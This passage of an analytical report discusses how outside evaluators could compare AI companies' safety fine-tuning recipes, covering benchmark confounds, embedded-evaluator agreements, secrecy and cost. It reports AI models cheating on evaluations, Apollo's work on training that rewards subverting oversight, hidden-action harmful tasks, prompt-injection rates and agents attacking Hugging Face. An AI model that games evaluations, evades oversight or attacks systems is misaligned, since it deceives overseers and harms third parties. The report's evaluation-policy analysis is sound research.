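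The ratio of a model's success rate on harmful tasks to its success rate on ordinary tasks is a fair measure only if flaws in the test setup lower both rates by the same proportion. The team's software discarded the models' private reasoning between turns, which may have hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini most. Suppose a model would succeed at 60% of ordinary tasks and 12% of harmful ones, a ratio of 0.20. If the software lowers these rates to 48% and 6%, because hiding an action takes more planning, the ratio falls to 0.125 and the model looks less dangerous than it is.

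Very large gaps between models still matter to people choosing a product. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often models cheat to get a high score in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best model tested, and attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time. A ranking of companies would put Google last on one test and first on the other, but the two results come from different Google models, so they don't describe a single Google recipe.

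### What more access would add

Each further step in access would fill in some of the missing combinations of recipe and base model.

| Access | What researchers could compare | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their fine-tuning data | Both datasets on any open base model | Whether the result holds on the developers' own base models |
| One developer trains its base model on a rival's data | Both recipes on that base model | The result on the rival's base model |
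| Two developers exchange data | Both recipes on both base models | Whether each tuned the other's recipe fairly |
| A third party trains both recipes | Both recipes on a base model that neither company controls | Whether the result holds for much larger models |

Current disclosures fall far short of this. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a 0 for explaining how it acquires data, because the system card for o3 and o4-mini mentions only broad sources, such as public web text and material from users and partners.

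In an exchange between two developers, each would have a home advantage because it knows how to get the best results from its own recipe. Let *d* be recipe A's true failure rate minus recipe B's, and let *h* be the number of points by which a developer's experience lowers its own recipe's failure rate. A's developer would then measure *d* − *h* and B's developer *d* + *h*. If *d* is −3 and *h* is 4, they get −7 and +1, so each reports that its own recipe is safer. The average of the two results is −3, the true difference. Averaging works only if the home advantages are equal and the recipes differ by the same amount on both base models. Otherwise, researchers can't distinguish a home advantage from a real dependence on the base model.

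A trusted third party could avoid the home advantage by giving both recipes the same number of tuning attempts. It could keep the data confidential and publish only the scores. Open models are the obvious choice of base model, but they are usually smaller than the companies' best models, and algorithm rankings can change with model size. The third party could reduce this risk by testing several sizes and checking whether the gap between the recipes grows or shrinks.

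### What the embedded evaluators can see

The commitments companies made in September 2026 are a partial step towards this kind of access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic had already given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, in 2024.

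Anthropic first named Faculty, consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Faculty and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, and that a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic later reached an agreement with METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, but not to user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in categories defined in advance.

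OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for subverting oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice such behaviour | Six people for four months; access to relevant training data and checkpoints |
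| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after fine-tuning | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

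By late November, the commitments had produced signed agreements but no assessment reports under them. Evaluators also have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property.

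These arrangements could still help evaluators answer questions that outsiders can't. Checkpoints from a single run share a base model and all earlier training, so METR can see how behaviour changed during that run without the doubts that surround comparisons of successive public versions. Apollo can look for training data that rewarded the wrong behaviour. But none of the agreements provides for applying one company's recipe to another's base model. METR is the best placed to compare Anthropic and OpenAI because it has agreements with both, but Anthropic's exclusion of architecture details and OpenAI's focus on a single run would make a full comparison difficult.

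### Secrecy, cost and misuse

Secrecy is the hardest objection to overcome. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes companies' fear that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. One proposed safeguard would bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time, which would also prevent the same people from comparing both. The article also notes that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. This is certainly true of fine-tuning data, which would let a rival copy much of a model's behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), these companies already work together to stop competitors from extracting results from their models, so they seem unlikely to exchange training data directly. Secrecy is less of an obstacle if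 a third party runs the comparison and returns only scores.

Paying for staff is a bigger problem than paying for computing. Testing two recipes on four open base models with four seeds each takes 32 runs. Large companies can easily afford that for SFT and DPO on models the size of the smaller Tülu 3, though recipes with long reinforcement-learning stages would cost far more. Skilled evaluators are scarcer than computing power. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers investigating the company had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who should pay for such work. Money from the company under examination creates a conflict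 of interest, so a shared fund that no single developer controls would be better.

The risk of misuse is a good reason not to publish everything. Safety data can contain working jailbreaks, and preference pairs can include harmful responses alongside good ones. A third party would also have to store partly trained models that do not yet reliably refuse harmful requests. Secure facilities would reduce these risks. The companies could also leave out the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, but then the comparison would reveal nothing about them.

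A trial could begin with over-refusal, where the examples are mostly harmless requests and a leak would do little damage. Each company would give its data for that one behaviour to a third party, which would train the same open models separately on each dataset. The companies would reveal only a small part of their recipes and could test the arrangement before anyone asked them for more.
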